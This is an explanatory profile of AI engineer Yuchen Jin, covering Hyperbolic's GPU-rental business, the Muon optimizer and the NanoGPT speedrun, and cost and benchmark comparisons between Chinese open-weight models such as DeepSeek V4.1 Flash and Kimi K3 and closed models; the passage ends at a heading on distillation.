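# Yuchen Jin on open models, cheap compute and Chinese AI

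## Who Yuchen Jin is, and what he has built and sold

Yuchen Jin is an AI systems engineer who works on the software between a model and the processors it runs on. In 2022 he co-founded Hyperbolic, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power for AI, and became its chief technology officer. Since at least June 2026 his X profile has named the data and AI company Databricks as his employer. He is better known for his posts than for either job. As @Yuchenj_UW he praises models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, and argues that AI computing can be made much cheaper. About 164,000 accounts followed him in June 2026. His posts probably appeal to people partly because he has rented out processors and run the models he writes about, which few commentators have done. That work also gave him a financial stake in what he argues.

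An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run, whether or not its maker also publishes the data and training code. The Chinese company DeepSeek recently released one, V4.1-Flash, under the MIT license, which lets anyone download, modify and run it, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. A base model is a language model that has only learned to continue text, before its maker trains it to act as an assistant. Inference means running a trained model to produce output.

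Training and inference both use GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor used for one hour, and companies rent and count AI computing in this unit. According to EconoTimes' *Hyperbolic CEO Proposes Market for Reselling Unused GPU Capacity* (2026), the exchange operator CME has proposed futures contracts of 730 GPU-hours each, which is one processor running for a month.

People who are free to download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, which take up about 552 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100, a processor that AI companies commonly rent, holds 80 gigabytes, so a user needs at least seven to hold the weights, and inference takes additional working memory. Most people who want to use such a model will pay somebody else to run it, and Hyperbolic went into business as one of the companies offering that service.

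### From internet routing to AI compilers

Jin trained in computer networks. The University of Washington lists his dissertation as *Systems for Analyzing Routing Policies and Localizing Faults in the Internet*, advised by Arvind Krishnamurthy. The internet consists of thousands of separate networks, each with its own rules about which neighbors may carry its traffic. Operators mostly keep those rules private, and when traffic slows down, an engineer at one end cannot easily tell which network is at fault. The dissertation is about systems for working out the rules and finding the faulty network.

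He did his AI work alongside this. Hyperbolic's profile of him (2024) lists three industry internships, work with two research groups on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and a project at ByteDance's AI Lab that automatically set learning rates, which control how far each training step moves a model's weights. Too high a rate makes training unstable and too low a rate wastes GPU-hours, so engineers often tune it by trial and error. Hyperbolic credits the ByteDance project with a significant speed-up but gives no figure. The company also presents the doctorate as a foundation for his later work on AI. The dissertation's subject supports that only loosely, though his experience with systems spread across many machines does carry over.

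After graduating in 2021, Jin joined OctoML, a start-up later renamed OctoAI, which Nvidia bought in 2024. Its engineers worked on Apache TVM, an open-source machine-learning compiler. It translates a model written in a general framework into efficient instructions for a particular chip, so the same model can run on Nvidia, AMD or Apple hardware without engineers rewriting it by hand for each.

Jin led Relax, a new version of the part of TVM that represents a whole model as a graph of operations. By Hyperbolic's account, he assembled six engineers at OctoAI and helped lead outside contributors from several universities and companies such as AWS and Qualcomm. Among other things, Relax addresses the unpredictable length of language models' inputs, whereas older compilers required the size of every array in advance. The Relax paper, which lists Jin among its many authors, came out in November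 2023, when Hyperbolic was a year old. It is one of two papers on his page at Hugging Face, the site where developers share open-weight models.

Jin's compiler work led fairly directly to Hyperbolic's first idea. In the company's profile, he recalls reading a post from the TVM community and OctoAI about running Meta's Llama 2 on a consumer AMD card, with similar performance to the usual hardware at a lower cost. He calls it "a eureka moment for me", because cheap consumer hardware could then add to the supply of AI computing. Hyperbolic's *Founding Story* attributes the eureka moment to Jasper Zhang, the co-founder and chief executive, in partly identical words, but there the discovery is how many GPUs sit idle. Marketing staff probably helped write at least one of these accounts, so what Hyperbolic published under Jin's name is weaker evidence of his opinions than his own posts.

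In *From the CTO*, a bylined note on the company's December 2024 funding round, Jin wrote that limited access to GPUs had held back his research during his doctorate and at Microsoft Research. He also wrote that he had watched colleagues stall or abandon projects for the same reason.

It is unclear when Jin left for Databricks, but his X profile named it as his employer by June 2026. AI Engineer's *Hyperbolic*, a company page that the conference organizer last checked on August 28, still listed him as Hyperbolic's chief technology officer. That page has a note that affiliations may be out of date, so his own profile is better evidence. He does not seem to have given a public reason for the move. Reynold Xin, co-founder and chief architect of Databricks, became an adviser to Hyperbolic in May 2024 (Hyperbolic, 2024). That connection may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it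 did.

### How Hyperbolic makes money

Hyperbolic started with two lines of business: renting out other people's GPUs and charging for inference on open-weight models.

McGrath (2024), in *AI company Hyperbolic raises $12 million in Series A funding round*, described the company's rental business, which buys unused GPU time from data centers and individuals and sells it to developers. Zhang gave the example of a Mac that its owner uses for eight hours a day and leaves idle for sixteen. The owner can accept a low price because those idle hours would otherwise earn nothing. Developers then pay less than a large cloud company would charge, and Hyperbolic keeps a margin.

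As an example of idle capacity, Hyperbolic's founding story cites more than two billion personal computers, most of them unused for over 19 hours a day, but very few of those machines could hold a large model. The company more convincingly cites firms that reserve data-center machines for years, then drop the project and leave the machines unused.

Renting from strangers is also risky, because a supplier could run a smaller, cheaper model than the customer paid for and keep the difference. To address this, Hyperbolic developed a protocol called Proof of Sampling with UC Berkeley and Columbia University. Sampling generally works like ticket inspection. Suppose a supplier saves *s* on each job by cheating and loses a deposit *D* when caught. If someone rechecks a random share *p* of all jobs, cheating stops paying once *pD* is larger than *s*. With a saving of $1 and a deposit of $100, rechecking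 slightly more than one job in a hundred is enough, which is far cheaper than running every job twice.

The first product Hyperbolic released was its inference service. Developers send requests over the internet to models that Hyperbolic hosts, and pay for what they use. Jin's compiler background mattered most here. He wrote in 2024 that the company's software ran on Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple processors, and that it produced 145% more output than vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, when running Llama 3 8B on an AMD MI250. This is Hyperbolic's own figure for one small model on one AMD processor, so it gives little idea of how the service compared on the Nvidia hardware that most AI companies use. The service also offered base models, which few other hosts did.

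McGrath reported that Hyperbolic was also developing its own blockchain and a token, due in 2025, that customers would use to rent GPUs and suppliers would be paid in. The early investors fit that plan. Polychain Capital and Variant, which led the 2024 rounds between them with Lightspeed Faction, are crypto investment firms, and the individual backers named in Hyperbolic's seed announcement include several founders of blockchain projects.

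| Date | Round | Amount | Main investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Pre-seed | $725,000 | Chapter One, Modular Capital, Samsung Next and others |
| Mid-2024 | Seed | $7 million | Polychain Capital and Lightspeed Faction |
| December 2024 | Series A | $12 million | Variant and Polychain Capital |
| October 2026 | Series A1 | $30 million | Walden Catalyst |

The first three rounds total just under $20 million. Manoylov dates the seed round to June 2024 in *Variant and Polychain Capital lead $12 million Series A*. In its own announcement of the round, Hyperbolic already offers Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in late July, so Hyperbolic probably closed the deal some weeks before announcing it.

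Hyperbolic's fourth round brought in a different kind of investor, including Dell's venture arm and Walden Catalyst, the venture firm that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, founded with a former Samsung executive. Hyperbolic now says the market has more than 300 GPU cloud providers with incompatible hardware and contracts. Its software, Forge, is meant to let customers use them from one dashboard. Customers can rent by the hour, reserve a cluster or take a private cloud, and the company plans an exchange where they could resell capacity they no longer need. It still offers inference, but now as one service among several. Hyperbolic says it has more than 250,000 users but doesn't say how many pay.

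### What he stood to gain

Jin's interest in open-weight models at Hyperbolic was direct. OpenAI and Anthropic do not hand over the weights of their leading models to a small start-up, so Hyperbolic could host only what other companies had released. Each good open-weight release gave it something new to sell, at no cost in research, and gave customers a reason to rent GPUs for adapting the model to their own use. As a co-founder Jin would gain if the company grew. His 2024 article puts belief and business side by side: "We believe that open source AI is the future", followed by a promise to host such models as soon as they come out. (By "open source" he means open-weight models such as Llama, whose training data Meta has not published.)

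Hyperbolic used Chinese models in its sales pitch too. In its founding story, the company claims that DeepSeek could have halved the cost of its R1 model by using Hyperbolic's GPUs, but it gives no calculation. The claim deserves no more weight than other advertising, because training a model of that size takes many processors joined by very fast connections, which idle machines scattered among many owners cannot supply.

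His interest in cheap computing was less simple, because Hyperbolic sells GPU-hours. If a new method halves the GPU-hours a training run needs, the company's income from that run also halves, at a constant price. It earns more only if customers do more than twice as many runs. Jin may well expect them to, and a low-priced seller has reason to hope for customers whom high prices had kept out. But someone who only wanted to sell more GPU-hours would have no obvious reason to publicize ways of using fewer, which is some evidence that he is sincere.

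The link is weaker at Databricks. The company sells software for storing and analyzing data, along with access to AI models from many developers. One of these models is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. "The open-weight frontier just arrived on Databricks", the company wrote in an X post that SocialPruf, an analytics site, has reproduced. In the same post, it invited customers to test K3 alongside other frontier models. Databricks can earn money whichever model the customer picks, so it depends much less on open weights than Hyperbolic did. Jin would share in any gain through his pay and whatever stock he holds, and one popular Chinese model would hardly change either.

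People who pay to use an open model may get little of its openness. Databricks calls the Kimi models "proprietary" in its terms of use. Customers may not use the models or their output to build anything that competes with them, and Databricks may cut off access immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach. Someone who uses Kimi through Databricks is renting a service, much like a customer of a closed model.

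Jin may still own part of Hyperbolic, since founders who leave often keep shares, but this is not public information. If he does, he has a stake in two companies that sell access to open-weight models, one of which has just raised $30 million.

### What he posts about

Jin's recent posts are less about open-weight models than his reputation suggests, at least in the one count available. Digg, the news aggregator, sorted 199 of them by subject in 2026. The most common subject, at 32% or about 64 posts, was Claude Code, a closed coding agent sold by Anthropic, whose models neither Jin nor Hyperbolic could download. Open-source models made up about 10%, roughly 20 posts, and the scarcity of GPUs 5%, roughly 10.

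The gap between 32% and 10% is too wide to be explained by how a few posts were labeled. It is good evidence that in this period he was writing mainly as a user of coding tools, with open models as a secondary theme. His employer, Databricks, also has a commercial interest in what he says about coding agents, because it makes Omnigent, which *Introducing Omnigent* (Zaharia, Uhlenhuth and Zumar) describes as a layer for combining and controlling several AI agents at once.

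But 199 consecutive posts are not a random sample of several years' writing. They reflect whatever people in AI were discussing in those weeks, so they can't show what he wrote about while he was building Hyperbolic. The subject labels also leave out his opinions. In a post labeled "Claude Code", he may be praising the product, complaining about its price or recommending an open-weight replacement. The count gives every post the same weight, though one widely shared post about a Chinese release can reach more people than twenty remarks about a coding tool. His reputation as an advocate of open models could easily come from a small part of what he writes.

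## How he argues that AI computing can be made cheap

Jin complains that researchers with good ideas cannot afford the processors to test them. He makes this complaint most fully in a December 2024 article, published under his own name, about his own stalled research. In the founding story that Hyperbolic published, he says he has "hit walls from compute limits more times than I can count". The same page describes a Stanford postdoc who paused his research because he could not pay for thousands of GPUs, and a start-up that gave up on training a model because renting machines would have used up too much of its cash. Hyperbolic names neither the postdoc nor the start-up, so nobody can check these stories.

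The cost of a training run is the number of GPU-hours multiplied by the price per hour. Through Hyperbolic, Jin tried to lower the price by bringing idle GPUs onto the market, and he also paid for research into training methods that need fewer hours. Since 2024, the hours needed to reach a given level of performance have fallen a lot, but the price per hour has risen.

### What an hour costs

Jin posts about GPU scarcity but apparently has no dated post quoting a rental price, so the nearest substitute is what his company, Hyperbolic, charged. In September 2025 it offered about 300 H100s at $1.49 an hour without a reservation, according to Blockchain.News' *Hyperbolic Offers About 300 On-Demand Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2025). That was cheap, because a month later one-year contracts cost $1.70 an hour, by the index in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and customers who commit for a year normally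 pay less than those who rent by the hour.

By March 2026 the contract price had reached $2.35, and on-demand capacity had sold out. In mid-October customers were paying $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Hyperbolic's undated page *High-Performance GPU Infrastructure* lists H100s from $3.19, more than twice the company's 2025 offer.

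Hyperbolic made its case for using idle GPUs during a glut. H100s had cost about $8 an hour in 2023, but *$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) reports that by October 2024 seven resale markets were selling them for under $2. In its founding story, the company even says that efficiency gains leave more machines unused. In 2026, however, GPUs became scarce even though efficiency kept improving. SemiAnalysis attributes the shortage partly to Anthropic's coding agent and partly to open models such as GLM and Kimi K2.5, which gave people new reasons to rent GPUs. A marketplace for spare capacity can undercut the large clouds only while there is spare capacity, because in a shortage the owner of an idle H100 can charge what everyone else charges.

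### The NanoGPT speedrun

The case for better methods has held up better, and much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality in the least time on eight H100s. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) gives the rules and records. The model started at 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The clock stops when the model's loss on a fixed sample of web text reaches 3.28. Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Since *e* to the power 3.28 is about 27, a loss of 3.28 is roughly what a model would get by guessing among 27 equally likely tokens.

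Contestants may change almost anything except the data. They have to submit enough runs to show that the average meets the target, because a single run can meet it by luck.

The starting point was a 45-minute training run by Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who publishes teaching code for language models. By early 2025 contestants had cut the time to about three minutes and the training tokens from 10 billion to 0.73 billion. Muon, the optimizer Jin helped test, accounted for a factor of about 1.35 in that fifteenfold speedup. Most of the rest came from many smaller changes. Faster attention code cut the record from 7.2 minutes to 5.03, and upgrading the software framework PyTorch cut it from 13.1 to 12.0.

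Keller Jordan, who runs the contest and invented Muon, argues that the contest tests an optimizer better than most research papers do. Papers that propose a new method often compare it with a badly tuned version of the old one. In the speedrun, anyone who could tune the old method well enough to beat Muon could claim the record. Seven researchers set the next twelve records after Muon was introduced, and all of them kept it. This is good evidence for small models trained for a few minutes, though it doesn't show much about large ones.

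### How Muon works

An optimizer is the rule that turns the model's errors into changes in its weights. The usual one, AdamW, scales the change to each weight separately, according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. For a matrix *W*, one training step goes like this:

1. The computer runs a batch of text through the model and calculates the gradient *G*, which gives the direction in which changing *W* would raise the loss fastest.
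2. It adds the gradient to a running total of earlier ones, called momentum: *M*ₜ = *μM*ₜ₋₁ + *G*ₜ, with *μ* usually 0.95. This smooths out the noise of single batches.
3. It divides *M* by its overall size to get *X*₀, then applies the Newton–Schulz iteration five times: *X*ₖ₊₁ = *aX*ₖ + *b*(*X*ₖ*X*ₖᵀ)*X*ₖ + *c*(*X*ₖ*X*ₖᵀ)²*X*ₖ, where *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750 and *c* = 2.0315.
4. It moves the weights against the result: *W*ₜ₊₁ = *W*ₜ − *ηX*₅, where *η* is the learning rate.

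Muon's novelty is mostly in the third step. Any matrix is a sum of separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In a typical momentum matrix, a few directions are far stronger than the rest, so an ordinary update moves the weights almost entirely along those few. Orthogonalizing the matrix keeps the directions and sets all the strengths to 1.

Calculating the strengths directly would be too slow. The iteration needs only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very fast, and it changes each strength *s* into *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵. Over five steps, a strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71, while a strength of 0.01 ends at 0.70. The strengths don't settle at exactly 1, but Jordan found that the model trains equally well with anything between about 0.7 and 1.3, and he chose the coefficients to reach that range in few steps.

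Muon is only for the matrices in the model's hidden layers. AdamW still handles the rest, including the input and output layers.

It is less clear why this helps. Jordan guesses that the weak directions matter for learning and that an ordinary update neglects them. *Muon is Not That Special* (Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2026) reports that random strengths work just as well, and so do inverted ones, where the weakest directions become the strongest. If so, equal strengths don't explain Muon's success, though this doesn't affect the measured savings.

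### What Jin contributed, and the $175 run

*Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) lists Jin second of seven authors. According to its credits, he ran the experiments showing that Muon also works in longer runs and on larger models, and he provided most of the H100-hours. The processors probably came from Hyperbolic, which was renting out H100s at the time, though the credits name only Jin. Jordan designed Muon, with improvements from others, and Jin is not among the contributors to the first 21 speedrun records.

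The main result at scale comes from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the same size as GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2. Trained on eight H100s, it matched GPT-2 XL on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, after 10 hours with Muon and 13.3 hours with AdamW. Jordan and colleagues also give a cost of $175 for training a model to this level. If that figure is for the Muon run, its 80 GPU-hours cost about $2.19 each, a little above the cheapest resale prices at the time.

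The 10 hours and the $175 very probably describe the same run, though the hours come from the write-up and the dollars from the code's front page. Jordan prices another 1.5-billion-parameter run at $233, against $576 for Karpathy's earlier version. At $2.19 per GPU-hour, $233 buys 106 GPU-hours, or 13.3 hours on eight H100s. That is exactly the time given for AdamW, so the figures seem to share one hourly price.

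However, Jordan describes the $233 run as a scaled-up version of the speedrun code of October 18, 2024, which already used Muon. Two different runs may have taken 13.3 hours by coincidence, or one of the descriptions may be wrong. If the slower run also used Muon, something other than Muon produced the saving of a quarter.

Karpathy later reported, in a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), that he had trained a model past GPT-2's level in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. He took many of the improvements from the speedrun.

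| Run | Processor-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | 5,376 (Google TPUs) | $8.00 | $43,000 |
| Muon run, 2024 | 80 (H100s) | $2.19 | $175 |
| Karpathy's run, January 2026 | 24 (H100s) | $3.00 | $73 |

Between the two later runs, GPU time fell by 70% while the hourly price rose by 37%, so better methods more than offset the higher price of GPUs. The comparison is rough, because Karpathy used his model's average score on 22 tests and the Muon run used only HellaSwag. At the October 2026 transaction price, the 2024 Muon run would cost $219 and Karpathy's would cost $67.

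The cost of matching GPT-3 has also fallen. *Speedrunning GPT3* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that comes close to OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020 on multiple-choice tests, at a cost of between $5,600 and $10,000. These are large savings for a doctoral student studying how training works, and they address much of Jin's original complaint. They are less useful to a start-up that wants to compete with current models.

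Finding the savings also costs money. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents spent two weeks and about 14,000 hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia processor, looking for better optimizer settings. Their best result needed 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. The company used its own idle machines, but the search would have cost about $56,000 at Hyperbolic's list price of $3.99 an hour.

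### Whether the savings last in larger models

In 2024 Jordan did not know whether Muon would work for models above 20 billion parameters trained on more than a trillion tokens. Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, studied this question in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). Its researchers added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step so they cannot keep growing, and adjusted the size of the update to the shape of each matrix.

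The second change corrects a side effect of orthogonalization. When all the strengths in a matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns are 1, its typical entry has size 1/√max(*A*, *B*), so weights in larger matrices are adjusted less. Multiplying the matrix by 0.2√max(*A*, *B*) brings its typical entry to 0.2, whatever its dimensions. PyTorch now includes Muon as a standard optimizer, and according to its documentation, this scaling lets engineers reuse the learning rate they had already tuned for AdamW.

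Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much computing as AdamW for the same result. It then trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

Kimi K2 was a much bigger test of Muon, with a trillion parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. At this size, Muon tended to push up the model's attention scores, which set how much each token draws on the others, until training became unstable. Moonshot developed MuonClip to prevent this. When the largest score *S* in part of the model exceeds a cap *τ*, MuonClip multiplies each of the two weight matrices that produce it by √(*τ*/*S*), which brings the score back down to *τ*. The Chinese company Z.ai later used Muon to train GLM-5, according to an Nvidia post about supporting the optimizer in its own training software.

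K2 and GLM-5 are strong evidence that Muon works in very large models, because a company that spends millions on a single run has good reason to choose its optimizer carefully. Nobody has trained K2 with AdamW for comparison, though, so the models are weak evidence of how much Muon saves.

The best controlled comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025), tuned each optimizer separately and found much smaller gains than the 1.4 to 2 times that earlier papers had claimed. Methods like Muon had an advantage over AdamW of 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. Wen and colleagues project that the advantage would disappear at around 7 billion.

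Jin measured a 1.33-times speedup at 1.5 billion parameters, well above that trend. If the true speedup was 1.1 times, a well-tuned AdamW run would have taken 11 hours, and Muon saved about $18 rather than $58. Wen and colleagues' figure is probably more accurate for models of that size, since they tuned AdamW more thoroughly. Their projection to larger models is less certain, and it is hard to reconcile with Moonshot's decision to use Muon for K2.

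Each Muon step also takes longer than an AdamW step. Jordan estimated the extra arithmetic at under 1%, even for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster version of the iteration, reports that the extra time grows rapidly with model size, but still considers Muon worth the extra time. No public comparison from 2026 seems to have trained a very large model with both optimizers yet, so the saving at that scale could be anywhere from close to nothing to Moonshot's figure of half.

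### Why Hyperbolic hosted base models

Even a finished model can be too expensive for one researcher to run. Jin wrote in his 2024 article that Hyperbolic gave priority to models users asked for. Hyperbolic hosted the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which Karpathy used in his 2025 video lecture *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* to show how base models behave.

Given half a letter, a base model writes the next sentence, while an assistant will often comment on the letter or ask what the user wants. A user who wants a translation from a base model might type three English words with their French equivalents and then a fourth English word, so that the most likely continuation is its French equivalent. Writers can use base models to avoid the usual assistant tone, and researchers can compare a model's base and assistant versions to see what the later training changed. But base models are harder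 to steer and haven't been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Running Llama 3.1 405B in practice takes a machine with eight H100s, which costs about $526 a day at the October 2026 price, whether or not anyone sends a request. Hardly any researcher would pay that to try a few hundred prompts, but a hundred of them sharing the machine would pay about $5 each. With too few users the host loses money, which is probably why few other companies offered base models. Hyperbolic does not seem to have published how many people used its base-model service. The service may have been worth running mainly because it reached researchers who might then rent Hyperbolic's GPUs.

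## His case for open-weight models from China

Jin has posted about Chinese open-weight models since DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. He next covered DeepSeek's January 2025 reasoning model, R1, then Alibaba's Qwen series, Kimi K2 in July 2025 (which Moonshot trained with Muon) and Kimi K3 in July 2026. In October 2026 he claimed that DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at one eighty-third of the cost, which is specific enough to check. His exact claims about the earlier models are harder to establish, so the evidence on those models tests the general case for Chinese open weights rather than his own wording.

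Jin's case is that the models are nearly as good as the best closed ones, cost far less, and let anyone build on them because their weights are public. A good release doesn't always support all three claims. In 2026, Kimi K3 came close to the American leaders but was fairly expensive, while V4.1 Flash was very cheap but fell well short on the hardest tests.

### DeepSeek V3 and the $5.6 million figure

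DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.79 million GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million.

This figure covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries and the earlier experiments with designs, data and settings. Anyone repeating DeepSeek's work from scratch would have to pay for the failed attempts too. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) recalls that people compared the figure with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic, which he likens to comparing one company's spending on apples with another's spending on food. He thinks DeepSeek spent less on a like-for-like basis, but by a much smaller margin.

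The assumed price matters less than the experiments left out of the estimate. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour for an H100, the same hours would cost $7.6 million, which is still cheap for a model of V3's quality.

It is unclear whether Jin, in his posts, treated the $5.576 million as the cost of one run or of the whole project. Hyperbolic's advertising claim about halving the cost of R1 fits the single-run reading, because cheaper rental can halve only the GPU bill, but the claim is weak evidence of how he read the V3 figure.

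Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of K2, could cause similar confusion. CNBC put its training cost at $4.6 million, and Moonshot did not comment, according to The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025). That figure is much less impressive if it covers only the extra training that turned K2 into a reasoning model, and not the training of K2 itself.

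A company's total funding is a better guide to its efficiency, because that money also has to cover failed experiments. Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2, points out in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Chinese labs have raised orders of magnitude less than their American rivals. He also cites Moonshot's own estimate that K3 turns computing into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 did. But he suspects that Chinese labs save some of the money by following others, because matching a known result is cheaper than achieving it first. If so, the low cost of Chinese models doesn't show how much a Chinese lab would have to spend to lead.

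### V4.1 Flash against Claude Opus 5

Jin's October claim rests on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the company Datacurve. Epoch AI describes it as 113 long software tasks from 91 open-source projects. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. A program checks whether the finished code behaves correctly, and the main score is the share of attempts that pass.

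The Next Web reported that in DeepSeek's own September results, V4.1 Flash scored 74.2 and Opus 5 scored 74.0. Yotta Labs, which rents out GPUs and sells access to models, says in its post *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026) that an October 17 update raised the DeepSeek model's score to 77.0. One task is worth about 0.9 points, so the September gap was less than one task and the October gap is between three and four tasks. Both gaps are smaller than the margins of error of 4 and 6 points that the June leaderboard gave for its top two models, so "matches" is a fair word for these scores.

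But DeepSWE no longer separates the strongest models very well. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 74.1 and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 at 74.3, both below the updated V4.1 Flash. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer test of command-line work, Yotta Labs gives GPT-6 Astra 57.9 and the updated V4.1 Flash 42.3.

DataNorth's *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* found the same split in DeepSeek's September comparison with Opus 5, with DeepSeek's model level on the familiar coding tests but behind on the newest and hardest ones. Early outside evidence in Franzen's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* (2026) also pointed to good value for money rather than a clear lead in ability. The October update narrowed the gap, and Osawa describes it in *DeepSeek’s Upgraded V4.1-Flash Model Shakes Up AI Industry* as bringing the model closer to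 the frontier. Jin's claim holds on DeepSWE but not as a general comparison of the two models.

The cost half of the claim is harder to check because providers charge different prices for new text that a coding agent reads, text that it writes, and cached text that it has already read. An agent rereads the same files and instructions at every step, so cached text can make up most of the total.

DeepSeek charges $0.15 per million tokens of new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for cached input, and doubles all three prices during Beijing office hours. Willison listed Claude Opus 4.7 at $5 for input and $25 for output in April 2026. If Opus 5 costs the same, it is about 33 times DeepSeek's off-peak price for new input and 42 times for output.

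Neither ratio is close to 83. Anthropic has usually charged a tenth of its input price for cached text. That would be $0.50 here, which is 83 times DeepSeek's peak price of $0.006. Jin may have used that ratio or compared the average bill per task, which also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

No public comparison of the two models' token use on DeepSWE seems to exist. The nearest figure is from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which covers an easier coding benchmark and reports that Opus 5 used 1.09 million tokens per task at a cost of $1.29. That averages about $1.18 per million tokens, far below $5, so most of the tokens were probably cached. The table shows a made-up task with roughly that token count and cost, assuming that both models use the same number of tokens.

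| | Tokens | Opus 5 (assumed prices) | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,000,000 | $0.50 | $0.003 | $0.006 |
| New input | 60,000 | $0.30 | $0.009 | $0.018 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.50 | $0.012 | $0.024 |
| Total | 1,080,000 | $1.30 | $0.024 | $0.048 |

On this task, Opus 5 costs 54 times as much as V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices and 27 times as much at peak prices. The ratio could reach 83 if the agent rereads even more cached text or if V4.1 Flash needs fewer tokens, but it could also be much lower. On the June leaderboard, copied in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026), Claude Fable 5 generated 119,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 generated 46,000, although their scores were only three points apart. If V4.1 Flash used 2.6 times as many tokens as Opus 5, the off-peak ratio would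 fall from 54 to about 21.

Even 21 times is a very large saving, so Jin is right about the direction and probably about the rough size. But most of the saving comes from using a small model instead of a large one. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Luna has cost $0.10 for input, $0.50 for output and $0.01 for cached input since September, according to Yotta Labs. The task in the table would cost about $0.026 with Luna, nearly the same as with V4.1 Flash off-peak.

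The saving also depends on who runs the model. Jin said V4.1 Flash would launch on Databricks, his employer, which does not have to match DeepSeek's prices. Yotta Labs offers the older V4 Flash at $0.33 for input and $0.99 for output, with no discount for cached text. At those prices, the same task would cost about $0.37, more than a quarter of the Opus 5 bill.

### How close Kimi K3 came

K3 is the best evidence for the claim that Chinese models are nearly as good. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. At its release in July 2026, it ranked second on Vals AI's overall index and third on Artificial Analysis's. It also came first in a public vote on web page design. Lambert called it clearly the strongest open model so far.

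K3 did less well on other tests. On a coding benchmark from Snorkel AI (2026), it solved 20.2% of the tasks and another Chinese model, MiniMax M3, solved 21.1%. Both beat Claude Opus 4.7 at a much lower cost, but no open model made the top eight. Datacurve itself measured K3 at 68.5 on DeepSWE, about six points below GPT-6 Astra, which came out later.

Lambert estimated that K3 had cut the gap between open and closed models from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. Mowshowitz put it at four months or more, with six as his best guess. Both wrote within days of the launch, when few people had been able to use the model. Lambert gave the published benchmarks more weight than Mowshowitz, who discounted them partly because Moonshot had run every test at maximum effort. Mowshowitz also cited a preliminary result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It placed K3 between Opus 4.6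 and Opus 4.7, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic and exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

Six months is probably the better estimate, because a few chosen tests can overstate a model's ability more easily than the combined index can. The gap may be wider on long and difficult tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, judged that K3's base model was about eight months behind. For ordinary coding, though, Dean Ball of OpenAI, who has an obvious interest, found K3 about as good as the best public models from early 2026. Someone satisfied with those models would lose little by switching to K3.

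Cybersecurity seems to be one of K3's weaker areas, though the evidence is thin. One security researcher found K3 worse than xAI's Grok 4.5 on most of his private tests, which include finding flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. On another private benchmark, K3 did about as well as GPT-5.5. A possible explanation for the weakness is that K3 learned partly from Claude, which refuses many hacking tasks and so would have given it fewer examples to learn from. Not all Chinese open models are weak at cybersecurity, since DeepSeek's own table shows V4.1 Flash ahead of every listed rival on the security test CyberGym. K3 does not seem to have comparable public results in mathematics.

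K3 is weak evidence for the claim that these models cost far less. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, which is 60% of what Anthropic charged for Opus 4.7. That saving disappears if K3 uses two-thirds more tokens than Opus 4.7 on a task, and several early users found that K3 used a lot of tokens. On one word-puzzle benchmark, it cost more to run than Claude Fable 5. Moonshot has since released a successor, K3.1 Pro, and reported that it scored 75.5 on DeepSWE using different agent software from Datacurve's.

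### The dispute over distillation

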